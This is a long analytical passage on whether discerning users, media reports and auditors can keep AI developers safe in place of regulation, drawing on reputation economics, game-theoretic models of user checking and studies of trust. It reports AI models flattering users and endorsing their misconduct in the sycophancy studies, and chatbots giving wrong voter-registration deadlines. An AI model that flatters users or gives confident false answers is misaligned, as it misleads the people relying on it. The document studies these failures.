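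News coverage is also uneven. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to identify and classify the AI harms reported in 31,252 articles from outlets in six countries. Social, economic and environmental risks got the most attention, and risks from the way people interact with AI got much less. In the United States, right-leaning outlets most often covered misuse by malicious actors, while left-leaning ones concentrated on social, economic and environmental risks. The study did not measure whether reports about particular developers were correct, but it suggests that a developer's chance of being caught depends partly on whether the outlets its customers read tend to cover its kind of failing.

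In the model, reports are equally likely to be wrong about safe and unsafe developers. Real outlets may be wrong about one group more often than the other, a possibility that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave for later work. The formula is easy to adapt, because a developer's reward for safety depends on how much more often the outlet recommends safe products than unsafe ones. If nine in ten developers are safe, an outlet that recommends every product is right 90 percent of the time but gives developers no incentive to be safe. An outlet that condemns every product also gives them no incentive. A high accuracy score is therefore not enough to show that a source of advice makes AI safer, since the source may be unable to tell safe products from unsafe ones.

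Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say that their game leaves out wider harms, including biased decisions about minority groups and copyright violations, and that government enforcement is needed to ensure safety in all circumstances. Their proposal is a stopgap for an industry that lacks effective rules.

### Repeat custom and price premiums

Economists had already asked whether customers could keep firms honest without the law. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assumed that no court or government enforces promises about quality but that customers share information perfectly. In their model, a firm that sells one bad product loses every customer for that kind of product from the next period onwards and cannot come back under another name.

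Even this is not enough to guarantee quality. If competition has driven the price down to what a good product costs to make, an honest firm earns no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing by cheating. For the firm to stay honest, customers have to pay a premium large enough that the future profit it would lose by cheating is worth more than the one-time gain.

Suppose an honest developer earns a profit of π in every period and the interest rate per period is r. Its future profits are worth π/r today. If cheating means skipping safety work for one period and saving c, honesty pays when

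π/r > c

If c is 0.5 and the interest rate is 5 percent, the premium π must be more than 0.025. A premium this small explains how reputation can work well for many ordinary goods.

But the firm may gain more than c if it can sell many more units by cheating. Klein and Leffler show that a high enough premium exists as long as a cheating firm would not expand its output more than about twentyfold, assuming an interest rate of 5 percent. They think reputation is unlikely to be the method of enforcement where a firm can produce far more of the bad product at little extra cost. Software is cheap to copy, so this is a serious worry for AI, although the computing power needed to run a large model limits how fast a developer can take on users.

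A premium also attracts competitors. Klein and Leffler argue that because customers would distrust a lower price, firms compete by spending on things, such as advertising, that lose their value if the firm loses its reputation. The money works like a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats. So a user who can't judge a developer's safety tests might still ask how much the developer would lose if it were caught skipping them.

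#### When cheating is hard to detect

It is generous to assume that customers communicate perfectly. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how the premium changes when they don't. In the simplest case, the premium must be at least r times what a firm saves by dropping from its promised quality to the lowest quality it could sell, which is the same condition as π > rc. Shapiro published a later version of the paper in 1983 as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*.

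If customers find out only after several periods, the firm keeps the saving in each of them, so the premium has to rise. With the numbers above, a delay of four periods raises it from 0.025 to about 0.11. The premium also has to rise if customers may never notice. If they detect the true quality only one time in ten, it rises tenfold, from 0.025 to 0.25, which is half the cost of safety. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers find hard to judge even after purchase.

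Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that better firms end up with more customers even when buyers judge quality poorly after use, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied. This effect would make AI safer only if unsafe products left their users dissatisfied. Someone who gets bad medical advice in a confident, friendly tone may be happy with it until it does harm, and perhaps afterwards too if she blames the harm on something else.

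### Racing for a short-lived lead

A firm that expects to be selling for a long time has reason to behave well to protect its reputation, but AI developers often compete for a lead of a few months. Suppose a developer knows the date on which a rival will overtake it, and that it will earn nothing afterwards. If it tests its system properly, it can sell for six months before that date, at a profit of 1 a month. If it skips the tests, it can launch two months earlier and sell for eight months.

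Leaving aside the cost of the tests, the careful developer earns 6. A careless developer earns only 3 if the press exposes it after three months and all its users leave. If exposure takes seven months, it earns 7, more than the careful developer. Discerning users can therefore discipline a careless developer only if they find out about its carelessness within six months.

The result changes if the developer can keep customers after losing the lead. Suppose it would go on earning 0.5 a month for another year. Care is then worth 12, and skipping the tests is more profitable only if the secret lasts more than sixteen months. A firm that expects to sell several generations of AI under the same name therefore has much more reason to be careful than one that relies on a single release.

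Klein and Leffler describe an extreme case in which a firm and its customers both know when its last sale will be. The firm will cheat on that sale because it has no later business to lose. Customers expect this and refuse to pay a premium, so the firm also has nothing to lose by cheating on the sale before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier sale, so customers never trust the firm. They can trust it if nobody knows exactly when the last sale will be, as is usually true of AI developers.

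Reputation is also more effective when a firm's sales are growing, because the firm has more future business to protect and a smaller premium will keep it honest. A firm with many products has more to lose if customers who feel cheated by one stop buying the others. A large company that sells office software alongside its AI assistant therefore has more reason to protect its reputation than a start-up that will run out of money unless its next release succeeds. But even a large company may care less about its reputation if it believes the winner of the AI race will face no serious competition afterwards. Price wars also weaken the incentive to stay honest, because they reduce the profit a developer would lose if it were exposed.

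Minimum standards can help where reputation is weak. In Shapiro's formula, the premium depends on the gap between the promised quality and the lowest quality that a firm may legally sell. If the law required half of the safety work and the government enforced it, cheating would save 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the premium needed would also halve. People who want careful products would pay less for them, but some who would have settled for a cheaper product could no longer buy it. Klein and Leffler suggest that government standards may be the cheaper method when a contract can't easily specify quality and the short-run gain from cheating is large. Both conditions plausibly hold for AI safety. Where they do, discerning users are better at rewarding developers who exceed a legal minimum than at substituting for one.

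## How checking by users changes the cost of regulation

Suppose a country sets a minimum safety standard for AI and fines developers that fall short of it. Users who check products themselves could lower the cost of enforcing the standard, or they could only take on some of that cost.

### What "less costly" can mean

At least six costs are involved, and checking by users pushes them in different directions.

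| Cost | Who bears it | Likely effect of more checking |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties large enough to deter | Unsafe developers | Falls |
| Rewards for regulators that catch violators | Government | Falls |
| Inspections | Regulator | Falls if users watch developers, can rise if they watch regulators |
| Safety work | Developers, and customers through prices | Rises, because more developers do it |
| Useful AI forgone | Users | Can rise, if users refuse imperfect but helpful products |
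| Checking | Users | Rises |

Lowering a fine that deters everyone saves nothing by itself, because nobody pays it. A lower fine helps where large fines are impractical, for example when a start-up couldn't afford one. A regulator could instead keep the fine the same and inspect less often.

The rise in safety spending is mostly welcome. With the numbers used below, spending 0.5 on safety turns a product that leaves its user 0.8 worse off into one that leaves her 4 better off.

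### Trust as checking less often

Bashir and colleagues take their definition of trust from *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), in which Perret, Han and colleagues point out that game theorists usually assume people can observe a partner's actions at no cost. If observing is costly, people have a reason to do less of it with partners who have behaved well.

Bashir and colleagues build a game on this idea, in which a user deals with the same developer for ten rounds, which might stand for ten months of a subscription. The developer is either safe or unsafe for all ten rounds. There is no separate regulator, and an unsafe developer pays the penalty F in every round in which the user adopts its product. Users choose among five strategies. The table gives the average payoff per round for each strategy when a check costs 0.1.

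| What the user does | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopts and never checks | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 |
| Adopts, checks every round and leaves after a bad one | 3.9 | −0.18 |
| The same, but after three good rounds checks only a quarter of the time | 3.95 | −0.18 |
| The same, but after three bad rounds checks only a quarter of the time | 3.9 | −0.13 |

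Users who leave keep paying for checks in case the developer improves. The fourth strategy is the one that involves trust, in the sense of reduced checking, and the fifth is its counterpart for settled distrust. All three kinds of checker use an unsafe product for one round out of ten.

### How far the penalty could fall

These payoffs imply a formula for the penalty, although Bashir and colleagues don't derive it themselves. Let a share s of a developer's customers check and leave after one bad round of n, while the rest always adopt. A safe developer earns B − c per customer in each round. An unsafe one keeps only a fraction 1 − s(1 − 1/n) of its custom, and earns B − F on that. The smallest penalty that makes safety pay is therefore

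F = B − (B − c)/(1 − s(1 − 1/n))

With B at 4, c at 0.5 and n at 10, this gives:

| Customers who check | Smallest sufficient penalty | Chance of enforcement needed if the fine is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 33% |
| 5% | 0.34 | 22% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 10% |
| 14% | 0 | 0 |

The required penalty falls quickly because the developer loses 4 per round for each customer who leaves, eight times what it saves by skipping safety. At about 14 percent, the regulator could stop enforcing altogether. That figure is close to the 12.5 percent of users needed to keep regulators at work in the earlier game, because both depend on a cost of 0.5 and a revenue of 4.

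The result is sensitive to those numbers. If safety cost half of a developer's revenue instead of an eighth, about 56 percent of customers would have to check before the penalty could fall to zero. If safety still cost an eighth but customers used the product for only two rounds, the share would be 25 percent, because half of the damage to the user and half of the developer's revenue would come before anyone left. With a single round, checking after use gives no protection.

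A developer that behaves well until users start checking less, and then becomes unsafe, is also harder to deter. The game doesn't allow this strategy, although it is an obvious way to exploit such users. Suppose a developer becomes unsafe after three rounds, when all its checkers have dropped to checking a quarter of the time. It then keeps each of them for an average of about three and a half of the remaining seven rounds. Without a penalty, checkers would have to make up about 25 percent of customers to deter this developer, compared with 14 percent for one that is unsafe from the start.

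### Why the saving may not last

The formula treats the number of checkers as fixed. Bashir and colleagues find three main outcomes that can last when users can change strategy. Which of these are possible depends on the penalty and on how bad unsafe AI is for its user.

| | Unsafe AI harms its user | Unsafe AI still benefits its user |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty above the safety cost | Safe AI that everyone adopts, or unsafe AI that nobody adopts | Safe AI that everyone adopts |
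| Penalty below the safety cost | Unsafe AI that nobody adopts | Unsafe AI that everyone adopts |

None of these conditions includes the cost of checking. A market in which everyone adopts safe AI is stable only if F exceeds c, so a regulator would need the same penalty even if no user ever checked. Checkers influence which outcome a market reaches and how fast, but they don't create new stable outcomes.

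To see why, suppose the penalty is 0.15, 11 percent of users check, and every developer is safe. As in the earlier games, more users then adopt blindly, because they get the same product without the effort of checking. Once fewer than about 10 percent of users check, developers profit by skipping safety.

Checking becomes worthwhile again only when enough developers are unsafe. With an unsafe developer, a user who checks every round avoids a loss of 0.8 in nine rounds out of ten, or 0.72 per round on average. If each check lowers her payoff by 0.1, she does better than a blind adopter only when more than 14 percent of developers are unsafe. If she relaxes her checking after three good rounds, this threshold falls to about 7 percent. So a low penalty combined with checking by users might keep most developers safe, but some have to be unsafe or users would stop checking.

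People who check for other reasons are an exception. A programmer who asks an assistant for code will probably run it anyway, so finding out whether it works takes her almost no extra effort. If enough customers are like her, a lower penalty could be enough permanently, at least for failures that show up when code runs.

### When checking becomes more expensive

Bashir and colleagues simulated the effect of raising the cost of checking when unsafe AI harms its user and the penalty is only 0.1, a fifth of the cost of safety. When checking cost very little, developers quickly became safe, and the most common users were those who become distrustful after a bad run. At a cost of 0.5, the market went through cycles, as in the game with paid media reports. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted AI without checking. Developers exploited them, and the users then stopped adopting AI, so the market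 ended up with unsafe developers and no customers.

The figure of 0.72 helps to explain the difference. Constant checking can still cost less than the harm it prevents when its cost is 0.5, but never when its cost is 1.

In simulations with 100 users and 100 developers who occasionally changed strategy at random, the two strategies that allow less frequent checking were dominant when a check cost less than about 0.2. At every checking cost the researchers tried, adoption was higher when users could choose these strategies than when they could not. A rule to verify everything might therefore do worse than a rule to verify a sample.

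The results were different when unsafe AI still gave its user a benefit of 0.8. Users adopted it widely because they had no selfish reason to stop using it, and only strong penalties made developers build safe AI. The same problem would arise with an assistant that serves its user well while harming other people.

#### Users who learn by trial and error

In these simulations, people copy others who do better. Bashir and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which each simulated user or developer keeps a running estimate of what each strategy has earned, usually picks the strategy with the highest estimate, and occasionally picks one at random. They repeatedly paired 100 users with 100 developers, kept the penalty at 0.1, and averaged the results of 50 runs.

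Safety persisted at much higher checking costs than before. With free checks, users split evenly among the three checking strategies, with somewhat fewer adopting AI blindly, and developers were safe. At a cost of 1, more users adopted blindly, but enough still trusted and occasionally checked to deter most developers from cheating. At 1.5, more developers became unsafe and more users refused AI. At 2, users stopped checking, then developers stopped being safe, and finally users stopped adopting AI.

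The outcome depended on how the simulated users learned. When they picked a random strategy 10 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, 56 percent of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2. When they learned four times as fast, they stopped checking sooner, and every developer was unsafe by the time the cost reached 1.5.

A short calculation suggests why random choices help so much. With a penalty of 0.1, about 11 percent of users have to check, by the formula above. Three of the five strategies involve checking, so if users choose at random 10 percent of the time, 6 percent check by accident, which is more than half of what is needed. If they choose at random 1 percent of the time, only 0.6 percent do. A real market may also have some people who check even though it isn't in their interest, such as hobbyists and researchers, but the simulations don't show how many there are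 or whether they test for the failures that matter.

### One auditor or a million users

Even if enough users did check, they would mostly be repeating each other's work. *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) explains banks partly as a way to avoid this duplication in lending. Depositors leave a bank to monitor borrowers once for all of them.

In a later article, *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (1996), Diamond gives the example of a business that borrows $1 million from 10,000 people, who each lend $100. Monitoring the business would cost each lender $200, so if they all did it they would spend $2 million, twice the size of the loan. Monitoring would save $200,000 in expected losses from bankruptcy, so it is worth doing once but not 10,000 times.

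Delegating the monitoring has its own cost, D, because the lenders can't see whether the monitor is working. If one round of monitoring costs K and saves S, and N lenders would otherwise each do it themselves, delegation is worthwhile when K + D is no greater than S or N × K, whichever is smaller.

We can make the same comparison for AI with invented figures. An assistant has one million subscribers, each user spends a dollar's worth of time on a monthly check, and a regulator can monitor the developer properly for $50,000 a month (k). The other numbers are the same as in the penalty example.

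- If users alone keep the developer honest, about 139,000 of them have to check, at a total cost of $139,000 a month. If they relax after three good months, the bill averages about $66,000.
- If the regulator alone does it, with a fine three times the cost of safety, it needs to monitor only one month in three. That costs about $17,000 a month on average.
- If 5 percent of users check, the regulator can reduce its monitoring from 33 percent of months to 22 percent. It saves $5,500 a month, and the users spend $50,000 worth of time.

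In the third case, discerning users can make regulation less costly for the government but more costly overall. With a million subscribers, the arrangement saves money overall only if each check costs less than 11 cents. With 10,000 subscribers, a check can cost up to $11, because only 500 people have to check.

Checking by users is therefore cheaper when a product has few customers, or when users can check it in the course of ordinary use. It also has an advantage when different users would learn different things. In Diamond's example, all the lenders would discover the same facts about the same business. But a hospital that tests an assistant on its own patients' records may find errors that an outside auditor would miss, and so may a translator working in a language the auditor doesn't read. A single auditor is cheaper when there are many customers, the test needs expertise, and the result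 would be the same for all of them. Testing for dangerous advice about common medicines probably meets these three conditions.

#### Who monitors the monitor

The comparison so far leaves out the delegation cost, D, which could be large. In Diamond's example, depositors don't need to watch the bank because it promises them a fixed payment and goes bankrupt if it doesn't pay. They only have to notice whether they were paid. A bank with two loans still has a delegation cost of about $141,000 per loan, some of it from the risk that the bank fails and some from the profit a banker must earn before monitoring is worth the effort. As the bank makes more loans whose risks are unrelated, the cost per loan approaches zero.

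AI auditing lacks both advantages. A user can't easily tell whether an auditor has done the testing it promised, because an untested assistant may give good answers for months. And an auditor that applies the same flawed test to twenty developers makes the same mistake twenty times, so auditing more developers doesn't spread the risk. Diamond notes that in practice borrowers' defaults are linked too, which limits what a bank can gain from making more loans.

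So a country with a corrupt or incompetent regulator might sensibly prefer to have users check for themselves, even though this is otherwise more expensive. In the example, checking by 139,000 users would be cheaper than a regulator if keeping the regulator honest cost more than about $122,000 a month.

### Relying on other people's checks

Schwartz and Wilde made the most optimistic case for careful buyers in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979). They argued that people who compare prices and contract terms can protect people who don't, because a company selling to a mass market usually finds it too expensive to tell the two groups apart. If enough customers compare, the company has to offer everyone the better terms.

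Estimates of how many discerning buyers a market needs already differed. Schwartz and Wilde cite an American senator, Paul Douglas, who thought that 10 percent of buyers could police the market for consumer credit, and a national commission that put the figure between a third and a half. Neither gave a reason for the number. Under the penalty formula, the share of customers needed for AI rises from 14 to 56 percent as the cost of safety rises from an eighth of revenue to a half, which suggests that no single number could be right.

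The protection also disappears if the company can identify careful buyers. A developer could sell a well-tested assistant to hospitals that run their own evaluations and an untested one to the public. Armstrong (2014), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, describes the same problem with prices. If shops can charge one price online, where informed customers buy, and another in the store, informed customers pay the cost of supply and everyone else pays the monopoly price.

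Where companies do treat everyone alike, informed buyers supply a public good, and too few people become informed because each customer in a market of a million can be almost certain that her own check won't change how the developer behaves. Armstrong shows that consumers as a group would be better off here if slightly more of them became informed, even after counting the time and money it takes.

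Regulation can make the shortage of informed buyers worse. In one of Armstrong's examples, two shops sell an item that every buyer values at 1 and that costs nothing to make. Finding out both prices costs 0.05. About 95 percent of buyers do so, and buyers spend 0.10 each on average, including the cost of searching. To protect consumers, the government then forbids any price above 0.50. Buyers now gain less by searching, so only 74 percent of them find out both prices. Competition weakens, and average spending rises by 70 percent, to 0.17.

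Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a rule cuts the harm an unsafe assistant does from 0.8 to 0.4 per round without making unsafe development less profitable. At a checking cost of 0.1, users would begin to check only when 28 percent of developers were unsafe, up from 14 percent. If the market settled around those levels, unsafe products would be twice as common but each would do half as much harm, so a user who adopted without checking would lose as much on average as before. A regulator can avoid this result by setting an expected penalty above the cost of safety, since developers then comply whether or not users check.

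### When an audit measures the wrong thing

When a single audit replaces many users' checks, everyone also depends on what the audit counts as harm. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models this with two AI assistants that compete for the same community of users. One seeks approval by doing whatever leaves the user feeling satisfied. The other audits itself. Before it acts, it scores the harm each option would do to the user and to others, and it may refuse a request or propose a safer version. Users hear about one another's experiences and sometimes switch to the assistant that seems more useful.

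The self-auditing assistant can win even if it is somewhat less useful to the individual, but other users follow only once the share who have chosen it reaches a tipping point. The result depends heavily on how people learn. Shared stories have to correct the approval-seeking assistant's exaggerated reputation much more strongly than newcomers underrate the self-auditing assistant. When Lewis-Sandy made the two effects equally strong, the range of communities in which the self-auditing assistant won shrank almost to nothing.

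An assistant can win the market without benefiting the community. If the audit gives great weight to honesty and little to greed, the assistant will be truthful with its users while helping them take more than their share. Users are pleased, the harm falls on others and appears late, and the audit finds no problem. This is not the usual case in the model, because such an assistant takes over only if it is far more useful to its users than the alternative. But once everyone has switched, the error persists because users have no competing experience to compare it with.

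This is a reason to keep some independent checking even where it duplicates an auditor's work. It is a weaker reason for regulation than for the assistants in the model, which grade their own work, because an outside regulator, a court or a legislature could change what an audit measures. Lewis-Sandy acknowledges that the model has no such means of correction.

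## Whether users can tell safe AI from unsafe AI

The models represent users' judgement as one number, the probability that their information about a developer or regulator is correct. Real users detect some failures much more easily than others. A programmer finds out within seconds that an assistant's code doesn't run, but she may never learn that the assistant's developer leaked the file she pasted into the chat.

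### Which qualities a buyer can judge

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. *Information and Consumer Behavior* (Nelson, 1970) distinguishes search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience qualities, which the buyer can judge only by using the product. An AI assistant's price is a search quality, and how well it writes is an experience quality. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) adds credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after use. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the repair.

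Most of the failures that matter for AI safety involve credence qualities:

| Failure | What the user notices | Kind of quality | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that she can check | The error, if she checks | Experience | The user |
| Wrong answer outside her knowledge | Nothing, until she acts on it | Credence | An expert in the subject |
| Flattery | A pleasant conversation | Credence | Researchers who compare the answers with outsiders' opinions |
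| Data leak | Nothing, unless somebody discloses it | Credence | Security researchers and employees |
| Biased decisions | Only the decision about her | Credence | Anyone with records of many decisions |
| Dangerous behaviour that appears rarely | Usually nothing | Credence | Testers who run many trials |

Whether a user can detect an AI failure depends on the user as well as the failure. A pharmacist would spot a wrong dose that someone managing her father's medicines might accept. But even an expert who is refused a loan can't detect bias if she doesn't know what the system decided about other people with the same income.

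When failures are rare, it is hard for a user to judge how often an assistant fails, even if she would recognise a failure. Suppose a careless assistant gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations and a careful one does so once in 100,000. A user who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that her assistant is careless should lower that estimate only to 48 percent after 1,000 conversations without trouble. A tester who runs 30,000 realistic conversations has a 95 percent chance of seeing the careless assistant fail.

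### How hidden quality drives out good products

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes what can happen when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. Its example is used cars, some of which are lemons, meaning they turn out to be defective. Buyers who can't recognise a lemon offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. This lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, so buyers offer even less.

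Careful AI assistants could disappear from the market if users can't tell them from careless ones. Suppose a careful assistant is worth $20 a month to a user and costs $15 to supply, while a careless one is worth $8 and costs $5. If half of the assistants on sale are careful and users can't tell which, they will pay at most $14, the average value. That doesn't cover the careful developer's costs, so the developer leaves the market, even though users value its assistant at $5 more than it costs to supply. Only careless assistants remain, and users will pay at most $8 for them.

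With these numbers, careful developers can stay in business if they supply at least 58 percent of the assistants. But a developer, unlike the owner of a used car, can change the quality of what it sells. If careful developers supply three quarters of the assistants and the price is $17, a careful developer makes $2 per user and a careless one makes $12. Some careful developers will then cut their safety work, and the share of assistants from careful developers may fall below 58 percent.

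Many assistants are free, so their price can't fall in this way, but developers have a similar incentive because safety testing that wins no users brings in no revenue. Akerlof thought that guarantees, brand names and licensing could keep good products on the market. Each gives buyers something to judge by when they can't observe quality directly.

### Whether people learn which assistant to trust

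Users might still learn from experience which assistants deserve their trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. An earlier group of students had got 47 percent of them right, about the same as guessing.

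Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change her answers. She saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation measured how much the student still relied on the assistant.

With this feedback, people learned quickly. The assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21 percent. The second experiment was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers. This time the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people 48 percent of the time, and the one that had always been right 38 percent. Jones and colleagues count the two as equally persuasive.

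So the students could judge an assistant by its record only when somebody showed them that record. The gap between the two assistants, which rewards a safe developer in the models, was 46 percentage points with feedback, but without feedback there was no gap in favour of the accurate one. Even the result with feedback may be too favourable, because competing commercial assistants differ much less than these two, one of which was always right and the other always wrong.

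The students also tended to rely heavily on the assistant at first, and to rely on it less only when they saw that it was wrong. If customers behave like this, they will start out trusting a developer that has no record.

#### Persuasive conversation

People may follow bad advice partly because AI systems argue well. In the third experiment, a conversation with the assistant was much more persuasive than a bare statement of its recommended answer. In the fourth, which gave its 401 participants feedback, people trusted AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent.

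True claims had little advantage over false ones. In conversations, the advisers did better with the truth only when participants were already very confident of their own answer. Flattering the other person was the tactic most closely associated with success. The experiments didn't vary how confident or fluent the assistant sounded, so they can't isolate the effect of style. They do suggest that people who don't know a subject can't rely on the quality of an argument to judge whether its conclusion is true.

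### Why users prefer flattery

Flattery is a harder problem than error because users like it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done 49 percent more often than people did. One set of requests consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only cases in which the forum had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them.

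They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of these, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the forum had blamed them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that did one or the other. The flattering replies had these effects, compared with the critical ones:

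| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21–28% lower | 10% lower |

People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the experiment with real conflicts, they were 13 percent more inclined to use the flattering model again and trusted it more. Participants often called flattering models "objective" or "fair".

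The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering model with one that disapproved of the user, and people may dislike unfair criticism as well as honest criticism. They had no neutral model because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. They also measured what people said they would do after a single reply or conversation, and developers have since replaced many of the models in the study.

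Users who mistake flattery for quality reward the developer that flatters them, which weakens the claim about discerning users more than simple ignorance would. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and suggest that regulators require companies to test for flattery before release.

Longer experience may not correct the mistake. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that flattering AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. It draws on five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. A user affected this way might well decide that her friends have become difficult and spend more time with the assistant.

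### Whether warnings and training help

Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025, and 70 percent said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Around three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, for instance by comparing it with other sources online.

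If this is accurate, far more people check than the one in seven who would be enough to deter careless developers in the earlier penalty example. But people may overstate how careful they are, and the survey didn't observe their behavior. Searching online also reveals only some failures, such as a wrong date, and not a data leak or a biased decision.

General scepticism about AI offers users limited protection. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from AI. Participants rated the supposed AI reply lower and trusted it less, but flattery changed their opinion of the dispute just as much. A friendly tone did not change the effect of flattery either. The Quinnipiac poll found that low trust in AI is widespread, but AI may still have a good deal of influence on people who distrust it.

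Warnings may be more useful when they tell people what to do. Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, found that people disliked general statements that AI can be wrong but responded better to advice to check the results. They also cite experiments with interfaces that warn users or help them verify an answer. Many of these interfaces helped people detect errors or work faster.

The evidence for training is weaker. Cheng and colleagues propose teaching people to expect flattery, much as some programmes prepare people to resist misinformation, but they didn't test the idea. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people whose questionnaire answers showed they liked thinking hard were the best at resisting persuasion. That preference may be a lasting trait that a course can't teach. There is much stronger evidence for giving people quick feedback on whether the assistant was right,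 but such feedback is unavailable for most of the failures in the table.

### Errors that a voter would miss

Users can miss ordinary factual errors, such as errors about voting rules. In October 2026, the Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. About 14 percent of the answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, and about 6 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

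*AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter has no reason to doubt a plausible date. She finds out it was wrong when she tries to register and can't, and she may not need the information again for two years.

The accuracy of the answers depended more on which chatbot a voter used than on which question she asked. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and got similar results.

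A voter could therefore have done much better with a different chatbot, if she had known which one to choose. Suppose she checks five answers from Claude and five from ChatGPT against official websites, and the two make errors at the rates in the test. There is a 71 percent chance that she will find more errors in Claude's answers, a 21 percent chance of a tie, and an 8 percent chance that she will find more in ChatGPT's. But this check requires her to look up all ten answers herself, which leaves her with little need for a chatbot.

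Omissions are even harder to notice. The States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* describes tests in which ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete answers to common questions and directed voters to authoritative sources less than half the time. A voter could confirm every sentence in such an answer and still turn up to vote without a document she needed.

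### Whether users can judge a regulator

Conditional trust requires users to know whether the regulator enforces its rules, but they can learn little about this from the results of enforcement. If every developer complies, a diligent regulator and an idle one will both catch nobody. Fines could rise because inspections have become stricter or because developers are complying less. To judge the regulator, users would need to know which systems it tested, what it looked for and what it did about the problems it found.

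In the United States, the public can't read the rules for testing the most advanced AI models, let alone see how well officials apply them. The Trump administration completed a voluntary testing framework in the summer of 2026 but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested information about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. Allen (2026) explains the lawsuit in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

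In September the government handed over 132 pages. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the seven-page framework itself among them.

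The refusal isn't evidence that the tests are poor. The government cited exemptions that cover classified information and confidential internal advice, among other things. A developer that knew the exact test questions could also prepare its model for them. But officials could say which models they had tested and whether any had failed without revealing the questions. As things stand, a user who wanted to adopt AI only under effective regulation would have to trust the government blindly or refuse every model that the framework covers.

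Commentators can't easily help the user either. In Balabanova and colleagues' game, commentators investigate a regulator only if the cost is low enough, and in this case it took a lawsuit to get even a little information. The secrecy is unusual because it involves national security and a voluntary scheme, so it is weak evidence of how open an ordinary consumer regulator would be. It still matters, because users are least able to assess the most capable models for themselves.

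### Letting other people judge

AI users could leave safety testing to experts, as most car buyers leave brake testing to engineers and reviewers. How well users can tell safe AI from unsafe AI would then depend on how accurate the experts are.

Business buyers have an advantage over individuals because they can more easily run their own tests. A hospital could collect 200 medical questions with known answers and put them to each assistant it was considering. If one assistant was wrong a third of the time and the other a tenth, the hospital would almost certainly rank them correctly. But if their true error rates were 10 and 12 percent, it would prefer the worse one about a quarter of the time. The hospital would also learn only about the failures it tested for, and it might not think to check whether the assistant flatters patients.

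#### How far published ratings agree

Outside testers have produced very different figures for how well chatbots handle elections and political information. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives a more favourable result.

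| Testers | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey Square Group | An error about voting that could mislead a voter | 6% |
| Dewey Square Group | Any wrong or outdated answer about how to vote | 14% |
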